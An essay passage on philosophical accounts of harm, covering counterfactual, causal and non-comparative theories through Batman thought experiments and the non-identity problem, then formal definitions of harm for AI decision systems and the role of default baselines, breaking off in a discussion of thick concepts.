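People who agree completely about what makes a life go well can still disagree about whether an event harmed someone. Suppose a newspaper also holds copies of the bribery records and will print them on Monday if the AI agent does not send its own set to the regulator. The official loses his job on Monday either way. Two people agree about what the job was worth to him and whether he deserved to keep it. One says sending the records harmed him, because he lost his job as a result. The other says it didn't, because he would have lost the job anyway. They disagree about the structure of the concept of harm, specifically whether harming someone requires making a difference to how he fares.

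Other disputes about harm concern facts or values. The two might disagree about whether the newspaper would have gone to press, which is a factual question its editor could answer. The argument with Socrates over whether exposure is good for a wrongdoer is about values. Philosophers try to settle the structural disputes by stating a condition for harm and testing it on invented cases, many of which feature Batman, Robin and the Joker.

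### The conditions

The counterfactual comparative account counts an event as harmful to someone if, and only if, that person would have fared better without it. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, explains that the test compares how the person actually fares with how they fare in the "closest possible world", meaning the course of events most like the actual one except that the event is missing. Because the baseline is what would have happened, the account explains how death can harm someone who feels nothing afterwards. Philosophers usually offer it as an account of overall harm. A painful operation that adds years to a patient's life is not harmful overall, only pro tanto (in one respect).

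Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, object that the counterfactual account can count a mere sign of harm as a harm. They imagine a being that by its nature knows everything, and so believes that Robin is in pain when he is. If the being had not formed that belief, Robin would not have been in pain, so the account implies that the belief harms him. A defender could refuse to reason backwards from a later event to an earlier one, but because this being cannot be mistaken, it is hard to imagine Robin being in pain without the being believing that he is.

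On causal accounts, as Zhou formulates them, harming someone is causing them to be worse off. Versions differ over the baseline. On the causal-counterfactual version, the event causes a state that the person would have been better off without. On the historical-baseline version, which Zhou defends, the event causes the person to be worse off than before. Zhou relies on common-sense judgments about causes and assumes that an event can cause a loss that would have happened anyway. If an event couldn't, a backup cause would rule out harm on this account too.

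The historical baseline can miss the harm of interrupting someone's recovery. Johansson and Risberg describe a mother who gives her recovering child a drug that makes some of his symptoms permanent. She plainly harms him, yet he is no worse off than before. Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, defends the comparison with the past but also counts ill-being itself as harm. On her view, harm is either a loss of well-being or the presence of ill-being, and the sick child meets the second condition.

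Non-comparative accounts need no baseline. Harman (2004), in *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?*, worked from a list of bad states that included pain, early death, bodily damage and deformity. In *Harming as Causing Harm* (2009) she generalised this to the claim that harming someone means causing them to be in a bad state. Shiffrin (2012), in *Harm and Its Moral Significance*, objects that Harman's list covers little besides health and does not explain what its items share. For Shiffrin, a harm is a state that clashes severely with a person's will. She also thinks that comparative accounts treat harms and benefits as mirror images, which leaves unexplained why preventing a harm usually matters more than providing a benefit of similar size.

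Rabenberg's *Harm* (2015) gives counterexamples to both views. Mice probably have no will, but people can harm them. Breaking someone's arm harms him even if he is too depressed to want anything. When a parent calls a child in from the mud, this thwarts the child's will but doesn't harm her. Harman's appeal to bad states avoids these problems but fails when someone falls from a great height and lands somewhere comfortable. It also fails when a brain injury leaves a genius with average intelligence, since the injury harmed her but she is not in a bad state.

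The case of the genius favours Matthew Hanser's event-based account. On his view, to suffer harm is to undergo a certain kind of event, such as a loss. For example, the harm is going blind, rather than the blindness that results. The genius suffers harm because she loses something, however good her remaining abilities are. Rabenberg thinks ordinary English also supports this view, since "being harmed" seems to mean "getting harmed".

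Under Johansson and Risberg's Negative Influence on Well-Being Account (NIWA), an event harms a person if and only if it adversely affects the person's well-being. They do not define "adversely affect", which they think people already understand from other subjects. For example, a stock market crash adversely affects an economy even if another crash would have happened in its place. An expert's belief that the economy is in trouble does not adversely affect it, even if she would not have held that belief in better times. Some influences are not causal. A dull delivery, for instance, makes a poetry reading worse by being part of it.

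### A second cause in waiting

The Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes. If he hadn't, the Riddler would have sprayed the same eye a moment later. Philosophers call this preemption, because the first cause acts before the second can. Batman would have been no better off without the Joker's spray, so on the counterfactual account the Joker does not harm him. Johansson and Risberg use a version without the Riddler, in which the Joker would otherwise have sprayed both eyes, although he could have left Batman alone. The counterfactual account implies that the Joker does not harm Batman in this version either.

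On the other accounts, he did harm Batman. Batman's eye was fine a minute earlier, it now hurts, he does not want it to hurt, and the spray caused the pain. Shiffrin also finds harm in a graver case, where a killer shoots an innocent person whom someone else would otherwise have killed at once. She still gives some weight to what would otherwise have happened. If someone has to harm one of two people, and one of them will suffer that harm anyway, this is a reason to choose that person. The comparison can therefore bear on what a person should do without settling what counts as harm.

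Hanna thinks the distinction between overall and pro tanto harm can defend the counterfactual account, because the Joker might harm Batman in some respect without harming him on balance. Johansson and Risberg reply that in their version of the case, Batman would not have been better off in any respect if the Joker had acted differently. A defender could say that the spray is pro tanto harmful because it causes a painful state that Batman would have been better off without, but this answer relies on the causal account.

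The dispute over whether the Joker harmed Batman is purely structural, because everyone agrees that tear gas is bad for Batman and the story specifies what the Riddler would have done. In real cases, people also have to find out whether there was a second cause and whether it would have worked.

In *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), Adam Wingårdh, a doctoral student at the London School of Economics, argues that investigation often cannot establish whether the victim would have been better off without the harm, because in most standard cases this is neither true nor false. If a car had not hit a pedestrian at noon, for instance, he might have had a pleasant afternoon or fallen down the stairs at the station, and perhaps nothing determines which would have happened. Yet few people doubt that the car harmed him. If Wingårdh is right, the counterfactual account fails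 in ordinary cases as well as exotic ones, and no fact can settle some disputes that look factual.

### Batman keeps the golf clubs

In Ben Bradley's best-known example, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, who would have been happy to get them, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. On the counterfactual account, Batman harms Robin by changing his mind, if Robin would otherwise have got the clubs. Bradley finds this implausible because he thinks that merely failing to benefit people does not harm them.

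Hanna accepts that Batman harms Robin, if only slightly. He argues that the Joker harms Robin by preventing him from getting a benefit. The Joker does this only by getting Batman to change his mind, and that change of mind affects Robin in exactly the same way, so if the Joker harms Robin, Batman does too. Preventing a benefit can be harmful, since a thief who steals medicine on its way to a dying patient harms her. But a critic can still deny that the Joker harms Robin, and then the argument gives no reason to think that Batman does.

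Part of this dispute is about facts. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin the Batmobile and decides against it. Hanna points out that if Batman had not made that decision, he might have dithered or forgotten the idea, and Robin would still have had no Batmobile. The philosopher Justin Klocksiem describes a similar case in which Archie buys a hat for Jughead and then keeps it. If Archie kept it out of selfishness, he was probably never going to give it away. If a snobbish fashion critic talked him out of the gift, he might well have given it to Jughead had he not met the critic. People who accept the same account of harm can therefore disagree about whether Jughead was harmed, because they disagree about what Archie would otherwise have done.

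Moral judgments can also affect what people count as harm. Klocksiem argues that keeping the hat is harmless partly because giving it away would have been more than duty required. Hanna thinks this moralises harm, and suspects that readers who blame the Joker but excuse Batman are judging the characters' motives instead of what happened to Robin.

On the historical-baseline account, Batman does not harm Robin, because Robin is as well off as he was before. But the same reasoning is harder to accept when someone blocks a rescue. Shiffrin imagines that Harry is about to save a person in danger when a third party stops him. The victim is in the same danger as before, so on the historical account the third party has not harmed her. One could say that she is worse off because she has lost the prospect of rescue, but Shiffrin replies that this brings back the comparison with what would have happened.

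Johansson and Risberg think it is unclear whether Batman harms Robin. They think it is equally unclear whether he adversely affects Robin's well-being, and they count this match in favour of their account. They challenge the counterfactual account with a different case, in which Batman gives Robin a very good set of golf clubs instead of the even better set he would otherwise have given him. Robin is much better off than he was before, and better off than if Batman had given him nothing, but the counterfactual account implies that the gift harms him.

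They also borrow a case from the philosopher Erik Carlson that shows how such verdicts can mislead someone trying to avoid harm. In it, Batman must press one of four buttons.

- Button 1 would leave him very well off.
- Button 2 would leave him slightly less well off.
- Button 3 would leave him very badly off.
- Button 4 would leave him worse still.

If Batman pressed Button 2, it would be true that he would otherwise have pressed Button 1. If he pressed Button 3, it would be true that he would otherwise have pressed Button 4. On the counterfactual account, pressing Button 2 would harm him and pressing Button 3 would not. Anyone who thinks a person always has some reason to prefer a harmless option to a harmful one must then say that Batman has a reason to choose the misery of Button 3 over the comfort of Button 2.

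### A person who would not otherwise exist

A couple conceive a child who will have a painful condition all her life, though her life will be well worth living. If they had waited a month, they would have had a healthy child. But a child conceived at another time would have developed from different gametes and been a different child, as McMahan explains in *Compensation for Wrongful Life*, so their daughter's only alternative was never to exist.

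Derek Parfit made this puzzle famous as the non-identity problem. As Harman sets it out in her 2004 paper, some acts that determine who will exist seem wrong because they harm the people they bring into existence, yet they do not make those people worse off than they would otherwise have been. So the couple do not harm their daughter on the counterfactual account. They do not harm her on the historical account either, because she was not better off at any earlier time.

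Harman's own account has no such difficulty, because the couple cause their daughter to be in pain. They also benefit her by giving her a life worth living. But if they had waited, another child would have received a similar benefit, so Harman argues that the benefit cannot justify the harm. She thinks the hard cases are those in which people choose whether to have a child at all, where no child would receive such a benefit if they declined.

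The event-based account distinguishes two cases that seem similar. In *Harming and Procreating*, Hanser begins with Parfit's example of a risky energy policy that changes who is born and later exposes some of those people to radiation. They undergo something harmful when the radiation reaches them, so those who chose the policy can count as harming them. Hanser then asks whether the same approach condemns parents who conceive a disabled child when they could have conceived a different one. That is harder to show, because the child has not lost an ability they never had.

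One can answer the moral question without settling any of this. Parfit appealed to an impersonal principle, on which it is worse if the people who live are worse off than the people who would otherwise have lived. Someone who accepts it can say that the couple should have waited even though they harmed no one. *Have We Solved the Non-Identity Problem?* argues that this principle cannot by itself explain what is wrong with polluting the world of future generations. Both sides of that dispute think the pollution is wrong but disagree about why.

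Asking whether a life is worth living involves values. Bradley (2012), in *Asymmetries in Benefiting, Harming and Creating*, argues that bringing someone into existence can harm or benefit them. Anyone who agrees has to judge how good or bad the resulting life is before deciding whether the person was harmed or benefited.

Applied to the simplest version of each case, the accounts give these verdicts:

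| Account | The Joker sprays, with the Riddler waiting | Batman keeps the clubs | The couple conceive a child with a painful condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual comparative | No harm | Harm, if Robin would have got them | No harm, if her life is worth living |
| Causal, counterfactual baseline | Harm | Harm, if the decision causes Robin's lack of clubs | Harm |
| Causal, historical baseline | Harm | No harm | No harm |
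| Harman: bad states | Harm | No harm | Harm |
| Shiffrin: clash with the will | Harm | No harm | Harm, if the condition clashes with her will |
| Hanser: events | Harm | Probably no harm | Doubtful |
| NIWA | Harm | Unclear | Unclear |

Under the causal-counterfactual account, the couple's act harms their daughter because she would have been better off without her condition, even though she could not have been better off without the act. This looks like a good compromise. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg grant in *Causal Accounts of Harming* (2022) that causal accounts appear well equipped to handle the main problems for the counterfactual account.

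Johansson and Risberg also have a counterexample to the compromise. A hundred fans queue to cure Batman of a disease, and the first gives him a pill that works. Any of the next ninety-eight would have given him an equally good one. The last fan's pill would also have cured him, but it would have tasted of strawberries and left him a little happier. The first fan's pill puts Batman at a moderately high level of well-being, and the nearest possibility in which he is not at exactly that level is the one where he gets the strawberry pill and is better off. The causal-counterfactual test therefore implies that the first fan harmed Batman by giving him the cure.

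### Better off by what measure

Every comparative account of harm needs a theory of well-being to determine who is worse off, as *Harm as negative prudential value* points out. Philosophers usually distinguish three kinds of theory. Hedonism holds that only pleasure and pain affect well-being, desire theories hold that a life goes well if the person gets what they want, and objective-list theories hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them.

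Rabenberg's example of the injured genius shows how much can depend on this choice. In one version, the injury also gives her average ambitions, so she no longer wants what she has lost. If she is more cheerful as well than she would have been without the injury, the counterfactual account combined with hedonism implies that the injury benefits her. The same account implies that it harms her if combined with an objective list that gives great weight to intellect. Desire theorists have to decide whether to count the desires she had before the injury or those she has now. People can agree about the brain scan, her test scores, her mood and the definition of harm, and still disagree about whether the injury harmed her because they hold different values.

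Whether an example counts against an account of harm can depend on which theory of well-being is assumed. Johansson and Risberg imagine that Robin strongly desires not to wear synthetic fibres but is wearing them, and that this causes nothing further. If having such a desire frustrated is bad for him in itself, wearing the clothes harms him without causing anything, and causal accounts miss the harm. A hedonist would say Robin is not harmed, so the example is no objection to causal accounts. Hanna defends the counterfactual account in a similar way. On a theory of well-being that gives no weight to owning golf clubs, Robin would have been no better off with them, so Batman does not harm him by changing his mind about giving them to him.

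The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished experiential interests, such as avoiding pain, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. Shiffrin reads him as holding that pain frustrates only experiential interests and so does not make a life go worse overall. Combined with a comparative account of overall harm, this view would have the surprising implication that a day of agony is harmless.

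Accounts that drop the baseline still need an evaluative standard, because Harman must say which states are bad and NIWA refers to well-being. *Harm as negative prudential value* tries to avoid a theory of well-being by appealing to what the subject disvalues, but this replaces one evaluative standard with another. A hedonist would still object that the vegan's meal only benefited her, because she enjoyed it.

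### Should philosophers give up the concept?

In *Doing Away with Harm* (2012), Bradley argued that the existing accounts of harm fail. He began with seven requirements for a theory of harm, which Rabenberg sets out. The theory should fit the clear cases, apply to many kinds of beings, identify what all harms have in common, and explain why harm matters to prudence and to morality. It should not assume that harming is wrong or that a particular theory of well-being is true. The counterfactual account was the strongest, but he thought cases of preemption and failure to benefit refuted it.

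Bradley blamed the concept itself, which he called a "Frankensteinian jumble". He suspected that people's judgments about harm are "muddied by moralizing", since they more readily call an act harmful if they think it wrong. He thought philosophers should abandon the concept, as chemists abandoned phlogiston, the substance they once thought burning things released. As Johansson and Risberg stress, Bradley does not deny that people have reasons to avoid what they now call harming others. He wants moral theorists to state those reasons in other terms, for instance that an act leaves someone in pain, or with a shorter life than she would have had.

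Johansson and Risberg reply that the failure of several theories does not show that the concept of harm is a jumble. If harm were several things joined by "or", each simple theory would be expected to miss some harms. But Bradley's complaint is that the counterfactual account finds a harm in the golf-clubs case where there is none, and adding alternatives to the account could only make it count more things as harms. They also argue that moralising does not support Bradley's conclusion. If moral disapproval distorts some judgments about harm, a theorist can discount those judgments, which makes the concept easier to define.

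They also offer NIWA as the kind of theory Bradley thought was missing. It identifies what all harms have in common and gives plausible verdicts on cases that are difficult for its rivals. Harm can come about in different ways and still be a single concept, just as murder can be committed by poison or by pushing someone out of an aeroplane.

NIWA achieves this success by leaving out detail, as its defenders partly admit. It rarely conflicts with people's judgments about harm because they apply "adversely affects" by making much the same judgments. Johansson and Risberg also suspect that no single principle explains why an influence counts as adverse. The explanation is sometimes causal and sometimes counterfactual, and sometimes the event is part of something bad. Bradley could fairly say that the jumble he described remains, now in the notion of adversely affecting. The reply does defend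 using the word "harm" in moral thinking, where a concept can be useful without a detailed definition, but it offers little help to someone who has to decide the case of Batman and the golf clubs.

*Harm as negative prudential value* calls Bradley's proposal premature and impracticable, because it is hard to see how moral theory could continue without the concept of harm. Rabenberg accepts most of Bradley's requirements but treats them as guidelines, so failing one does not rule out a theory. *Doing Away with Skepticism about Harm* (2025) examines a wider range of sceptical claims, including that the concept is defective and that harm is morally insignificant, and argues that none of them is convincing. Better theories might answer the first of these claims, which concerns the concept's structure, but the second concerns values, and someone could have a perfect definition of harm and still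 think that moralists make too much of it.

Alastair Norcross defends a milder scepticism, on which an act harms someone only relative to an alternative, and the conversational context determines which alternative is relevant. *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the standard counterfactual account against him. Johansson and Risberg object that the standard for "harmful" does not change with context as the standard for "tall" does. A person who is tall among her colleagues may not be tall among basketball players, but a mosquito bite is still harmful in a conversation about deaths. The example shows that small harms remain harms beside large ones, but it does not address Norcross's claim, which concerns which alternative an act is compared with. If his claim is true, the two people arguing about the official can both be right. Sending the records did the official no harm compared with the newspaper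 printing its copies, but it did harm him compared with nobody finding out.

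## Value choices inside formal definitions of harm

A program cannot calculate whether sending the records harmed the official until someone specifies which alternative to compare that action with. Two mathematical definitions of harm, both written with AI systems in mind, require the user to choose that alternative. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turns the counterfactual comparative account into a statistical measure. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) starts from the idea that harm is something an action causes. Bengio and colleagues do not take a position on which definition is right.

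### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens and colleagues begin with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the other 40 per cent, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. Both treatments have an 80 per cent survival rate, so a program that compares only survival rates would rate them equally. Richens and colleagues hold that doctors favour treatment 1 because treatment 2 kills some people who would have survived untreated, and treatment 1 does not.

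Both definitions rely on causal models, which are sets of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. Some variables, such as a patient's genetic traits, get their values from outside the model, and these values together with the equations determine everything else. To find out what would have happened to a patient under a different treatment, one keeps the traits the same, changes the treatment and solves the equations again. Researchers cannot observe this outcome directly in any trial, because a patient who took a drug cannot also have gone without it.

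For the two treatments, Richens and colleagues assume three independent traits. Half of patients are robust, meaning they would recover without treatment. Forty per cent are resistant to treatment 1, and 20 per cent have a fatal allergy to treatment 2. Patients on treatment 1 die only if they are resistant and not robust, so 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 of them survive. Patients on treatment 2 die only if they are allergic, so 0.8 of them also survive.

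### Harm compared with a default action

Richens and colleagues define the harm of an action a, in circumstances x and with outcome y, as

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)},

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes y*. The symbol ā stands for a default action, and Y_ā for the outcome that the default would have produced. U is a utility function, which assigns a number to how well things go for the person affected. In words: take each outcome that the default might have led to, work out how much better off the person would have been, and weight that loss by its probability. If the person would have been worse off under the default, the harm is zero and not negative, so saving one patient does not cancel the death of another. To estimate harm before acting, one averages h over the outcomes that the action might have.

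Whoever applies the formula must choose the utility function U and the default action ā. In the medical example, Richens and colleagues set U to 1 if the patient lives and 0 if the patient dies, which leaves out pain, disability and expense. Expected harm is then the probability that a patient dies under the chosen treatment and would have lived under the default.

Suppose a doctor gives treatment 2. If every death from the drug counts as harm, the probability of harm is 0.20. If the default is no treatment, only the deaths of robust patients count, and the probability is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, the figure Richens and colleagues report. If the default is treatment 1, the probability is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, because 80 per cent of the allergic patients would have survived on treatment 1. Richens and colleagues do not calculate this last figure, but it follows from their model. The causal model is the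 same throughout, and only the baseline changes. A guardrail that blocked any action with a probability of harm above 0.15 would allow treatment 2 if its baseline were no treatment, and block it if its baseline were treatment 1.

The same model gives a harm figure for every pairing of action and default. Richens and colleagues calculate the harm of the two treatments compared with no treatment, and the remaining figures come from applying their definition to the other pairs.

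| Action | Default: no treatment | Default: treatment 1 | Default: treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0 |

If treatment 2 is the default, treatment 1 becomes the more harmful drug. The doctors' supposed preference for treatment 1 therefore depends on the choice of default as well as on the facts about the drugs.

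Beckers and colleagues object that an action never counts as harmful when it is itself the default. A doctor may follow the guidelines and prescribe a drug that causes a rare and terrible reaction. They argue that the doctor has clearly harmed the patient, yet the harm is zero if the default is what the guidelines recommend. Richens and colleagues reply that the zero means only that an action is no worse than itself, and that someone who wants to know about the reaction should use no treatment as the default. This answers the objection, but it relies on the person asking to choose the right comparison.

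The figures also depend on the factual assumption that allergy is independent of robustness. Treatment 2's harm against no treatment would be 0 if only patients who were going to die anyway had the allergy, and 0.20 if only robust patients had it. Survival rates would be the same in all these cases, so a trial that recorded only survival could not show which one is true. Research on the allergy might, but it would not determine which default a doctor should use.

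Changing the default from one comparison to the next causes a further problem. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025), a separate paper subtitled *A Counter-argument*, uses tuberculosis treatments to show that pairwise comparisons of counterfactual harm can go round in a circle once there are more than two treatments. A small invented case shows how. Three types of patient are equally common, and each drug cures one type, half-cures another and kills the third:

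| Patient type | Drug A | Drug B | Drug C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cured | Half-cured | Dies |
| 2 | Dies | Cured | Half-cured |
| 3 | Half-cured | Dies | Cured |

Two-thirds of patients do worse on treatment B than on A, two-thirds do worse on C than on B, and two-thirds do worse on A than on C. Someone who wants to harm as few people as possible would therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Using the same default for every comparison avoids this circle, but the ranking then depends on the choice of default. The preferred definition in the 2025 paper is "interventionist". It uses the outcomes under each treatment separately and does not produce such circles.

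### What a record of outcomes leaves out

To make AI systems consider harm when they choose actions, Richens and colleagues replace the utility U with U − λh, where h is harm and λ, which they call harm aversion, sets how much extra weight harm gets. If the default is no treatment, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so any positive λ favours treatment 1.

They illustrate the method with a published model of how patients with schizoaffective disorder respond to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. As λ rises from 0 to 100, the best daily dose falls from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams. A dose somewhat below the most effective one can cut expected harm by 90 per cent while giving up only 2 per cent of the benefit. But U here measures only improvement in symptoms, so a patient whose symptoms improve but who develops a severe side effect counts as unharmed.

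Their main theorems concern systems that ignore counterfactual harm. They call an action strictly harmful if some other action has at least as high an expected utility and a lower expected harm. Treatment 2 is strictly harmful when the default is no treatment, because treatment 1 saves as many people and harms none. A factual objective is a score that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome. Almost all standard training methods use factual objectives, including ones learned from human feedback.

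Richens and colleagues prove that no factual objective can reliably build in harm aversion, for instance by counting a death after treatment 2 as worse than a death after treatment 1. For any such objective, there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes after which a policy with the best possible score is strictly harmful, even if the system is retrained under the new conditions. The theorem applies when there are a default action and at least two others, and when the person's utility depends on the outcome and not just on the system's action.

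The proof uses two worlds in which every treatment has the same outcome statistics. In one world, a drug mostly kills patients who would have lived without it, while in the other it mostly kills patients who were dying anyway. A factual objective gives each drug the same score in both worlds. But this drug is more harmful than a rival drug in one world and less harmful in the other, so the objective must rank the two drugs wrongly in at least one. Maximising U − λh avoids the problem for any positive λ.

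The theorem shows that such a change exists for every factual objective, but it does not establish how often one would occur in practice. It also applies to harm measured against a given default, so it cannot be used to choose that default.

Beckers and colleagues raise a different problem in a second paper. If no treatment is the default, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody, and so seems preferable to one that gives treatment 2. Richens and colleagues can answer part of this, because their score includes benefits. Treating nobody scores 0.5 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so treatment 2 scores higher as long as λ is below 3. But a guardrail that checks only the probability of harm would always let the hospital turn patients away.

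### A default that depends on custom

Beckers and colleagues use a default utility, d, where Richens and colleagues use a default action. On their definition, an action harms a person in a particular case if two conditions hold:

- The person's actual outcome has a utility below d.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

They call the harm strict if, in addition, the alternative would not really have left the person worse off than they are.

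The definition's test for causation, which comes from earlier work by Halpern, is to change the action while holding some other facts as they actually were, and see whether the outcome changes. In one of Ben Bradley's examples, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball that would have killed him hits his body. Without the heart attack, he would still have died. But the cannonball did not actually kill him, and if we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death, and the definition avoids the problem that a backup cause poses for the simple counterfactual account.

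For the two treatments, this definition gives different results from those of Richens and colleagues. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) take being cured as the default because such effective treatments exist. Treatment 2 then harms everyone it kills, 20 per cent of patients, including those the disease would have killed. Treatment 1 harms 16 per cent, because 20 per cent of patients die on it and treatment 2 would have saved four-fifths of them. (The earlier figure of 0.16 counted different patients, those who die from treatment 2.) Richens and colleagues object that doctors would call a drug like treatment 1 less effective, and would not say that it harmed the patients it failed to cure.

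The utility function U and the default d are both inputs, and Beckers and colleagues say that both need a justification in each case. They normally use the affected person's own utility function, but when a parent refuses to buy a child ice cream, they would allow the parent's to replace the child's. They give no general method for choosing d and argue that we should not expect one, because cases with the same causal structure can call for different verdicts.

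Their example is a customer who considers tipping a waiter but keeps the money. They find it natural to say that the customer harmed the waiter in the United States, where waiters live partly on tips and nearly always get them, but not in European countries where nobody expects a tip. The equations and the utilities can be the same in both places, so something else must explain the different judgments. By the same reasoning, they say that Batman does not harm Robin by keeping a set of golf clubs if Robin has no reason to expect them, but does harm him if Robin is his caddy and has received a new set every season.

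Beckers and colleagues regard disagreement about the default as a "feature" of the definition. People who dispute whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending the patient's life may disagree only about the default, which is the level of well-being to compare death with. The definition helps them locate the disagreement but cannot settle it. As further support, *Quantifying Harm* cites an experiment by Rigoli and colleagues, in which people chose differently between identical gambles depending on whether rewards in the setting were high or low. Rigoli and colleagues attributed this to a change in the utility function. Beckers and colleagues say a change in the default would explain it equally well, so the experiment doesn't favour either explanation.

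The tipping case is a good argument that causal structure and utility are not enough to define harm. But the examples don't distinguish what usually happens from what a person is entitled to. A waiter in New York can expect a tip in both senses. The two senses conflict when a farm has withheld part of its workers' wages every month for years. Withholding the money again harms nobody if the default is what usually happens, but it harms every worker if the default is what the farm owes. A survey could establish the usual practice, but what the farm owes is at least partly a moral question.

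The choice of alternatives matters too. In another of their examples, a self-driving car is 8 seconds from hitting a stationary car but is designed to give its driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into a safety fence instead and injures him, though less badly than a collision would have. If the model contains only two options, hitting the fence and doing nothing, the car harms Bob, because he would have been unhurt if it had avoided the fence and still, as actually happened, not hit the stationary car. But the harm is not strict, since doing nothing would in fact have been worse. Bob says that he could have swerved to safety if the car had alerted him. If he is right, adding that option to the model makes the harm strict. Engineers can assess his claim, but whether the manufacturer was free to leave the option out depends on what it owed him.

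### Adding up harm to many people

An AI system that sets vaccination policy or drives a fleet of cars affects many people at once, and someone has to decide how to combine the harms. The simplest rule, adding them up, assumes that a unit of harm matters equally no matter who suffers it, which no causal model can establish.

*Quantifying Harm* tests the rule on a familiar case. Five patients will die without organ transplants, and a hospital could save them by killing Billy, a healthy passer-by, for his organs. Adding up utilities favours killing him. Beckers and colleagues take the default to be that everyone continues in their current state of health, and conclude that killing Billy harms him while sparing him harms nobody. For the five patients, this default has to mean that their illnesses run their course and kill them. If their default were staying alive, as Billy's is, leaving them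 to die would harm all five. Yet in the two-treatment example, Beckers and colleagues took being cured as the default for people with a fatal disease. The difference seems to be that those patients have a fair claim to a drug, while nobody has a claim to Billy's heart. That is a reasonable moral view, and the choice of default builds it into the calculation from the start.

Beckers and colleagues think that simply adding up harms also misses unfairness. Suppose a policy harms 1,000 people, by one unit each, in a population of 100,000. People would object more strongly if all the victims came from one poor minority than if chance had picked them. Their proposed rule adds a penalty, α, when the average harm to some group exceeds the average for everyone by more than a threshold, β. If the 1,000 victims all belonged to a group of 2,000, the group's average harm would be 0.5 and the population's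 0.01, so the penalty would apply if β were 0.1. Someone has to choose α and β and list the protected groups in advance.

Beckers and colleagues also allow an adjustment for small probabilities. In their example, driving at the speed limit carries a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal accident per trip, and driving at 80 per cent of the limit halves it. Minimising expected harm favours the slower speed, but most people prefer cars that drive at the limit. A weighting function that treats such tiny probabilities as zero can match this preference. Over a billion trips, however, the faster policy would kill about 500 more people, and the weighted total would include none of them. Beckers and colleagues accept that a policy-maker must weigh how people do treat risks against how they should.

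### An objective number, once someone states the inputs

Richens and colleagues give a good argument that these choices don't make harm subjective. Every measure of a treatment's effect needs a baseline, and measuring a drug's effect on blood pressure against a placebo doesn't make the result a matter of opinion. They define a "harm query" as a question that comes with a causal model, a utility function, a default action and, if needed, a list of the causal paths to consider. Given all of these, the answer can be calculated. A doctor who thinks no treatment is an absurd baseline can still work out that treatment 2's harm against it is 0.10.

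*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) applies a counterfactual definition of harm to systems that help an expert classify cases by offering a set of possible answers. The baseline is the answer the expert would have given alone, so the system can do harm only in cases the expert would have got right unaided. The user chooses how much average harm to allow, and the method looks for settings that stay within that limit. People can use such a system without agreeing on a general definition of harm, as long as they agree on which answers are correct.

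Richens and colleagues acknowledge that a question about harm has no general answer without a baseline. They call "was this action harmful?" ambiguous and leave the choice of inputs to the practitioner. A guardrail's designer might enter "The action causes harm to someone", which is ambiguous in the same way. Richens and colleagues add that the context usually implies a baseline. This is true of many questions people ask one another, and a predictor might learn to fill in the baseline as people do.

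But choosing which causal paths to count can take a lot of moral judgment, as two examples from Richens and colleagues show. In one, a thief steals one of Bob's two dollars, which happens to stop a better thief from taking both. In the other, an onlooker shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. Richens and colleagues judge that the thief harmed his victim and the onlooker didn't, although the two cases have the same causal model with different labels. They reach these verdicts by leaving out the effect on the second thief but including the effect on the torturer, because that gives what they call the "morally relevant" harm.

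The choice of default can depend on duty in the same way. In two examples from Richens and colleagues, someone leaves a patient with the fatal disease untreated. One is a doctor whose guidelines require treatment 1, so the default is treatment 1. The other is a passing stranger with no duty of care, so the default is to do nothing. In their model, the doctor's inaction has an expected harm of 0.30 and the stranger's has none, although the patient's chances are the same in both cases.

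## Whether the evaluation in "harm" can be separated from the description

The doctor and the stranger get different harm figures because someone has built a duty into the doctor's default. A designer who wants to keep such judgments out of the predictor might try to separate the evaluation in "harm" from the description. People would judge whether something was bad for the official, and the predictor would get only a description of what happened to him, worded to cover exactly the same cases as "harm". Philosophers have argued since the early 1980s over whether anyone can divide a thick concept in this way.

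### The disentangling argument

John McDowell argued in *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981) that there may be no such description to find. His opponents were non-cognitivists, who hold that evaluative language mainly expresses attitudes such as approval instead of stating facts. *Disentangling the Thick Concept Argument* sets out the simple account of thick words held by two of them, Charles Stevenson and R. M. Hare. On their view, someone who calls an act cruel claims that it has certain purely descriptive qualities and expresses disapproval of it because of them. The descriptive qualities alone would then determine which acts are cruel.

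The argument against this has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If a description alone settles which cases a thick word covers, then someone could learn to pick out those cases, including new ones, without understanding the evaluation.
2. Nobody could do that. A person with no grasp of the point of the evaluation would go wrong when new cases came up.
3. So no description alone settles which cases the word covers.

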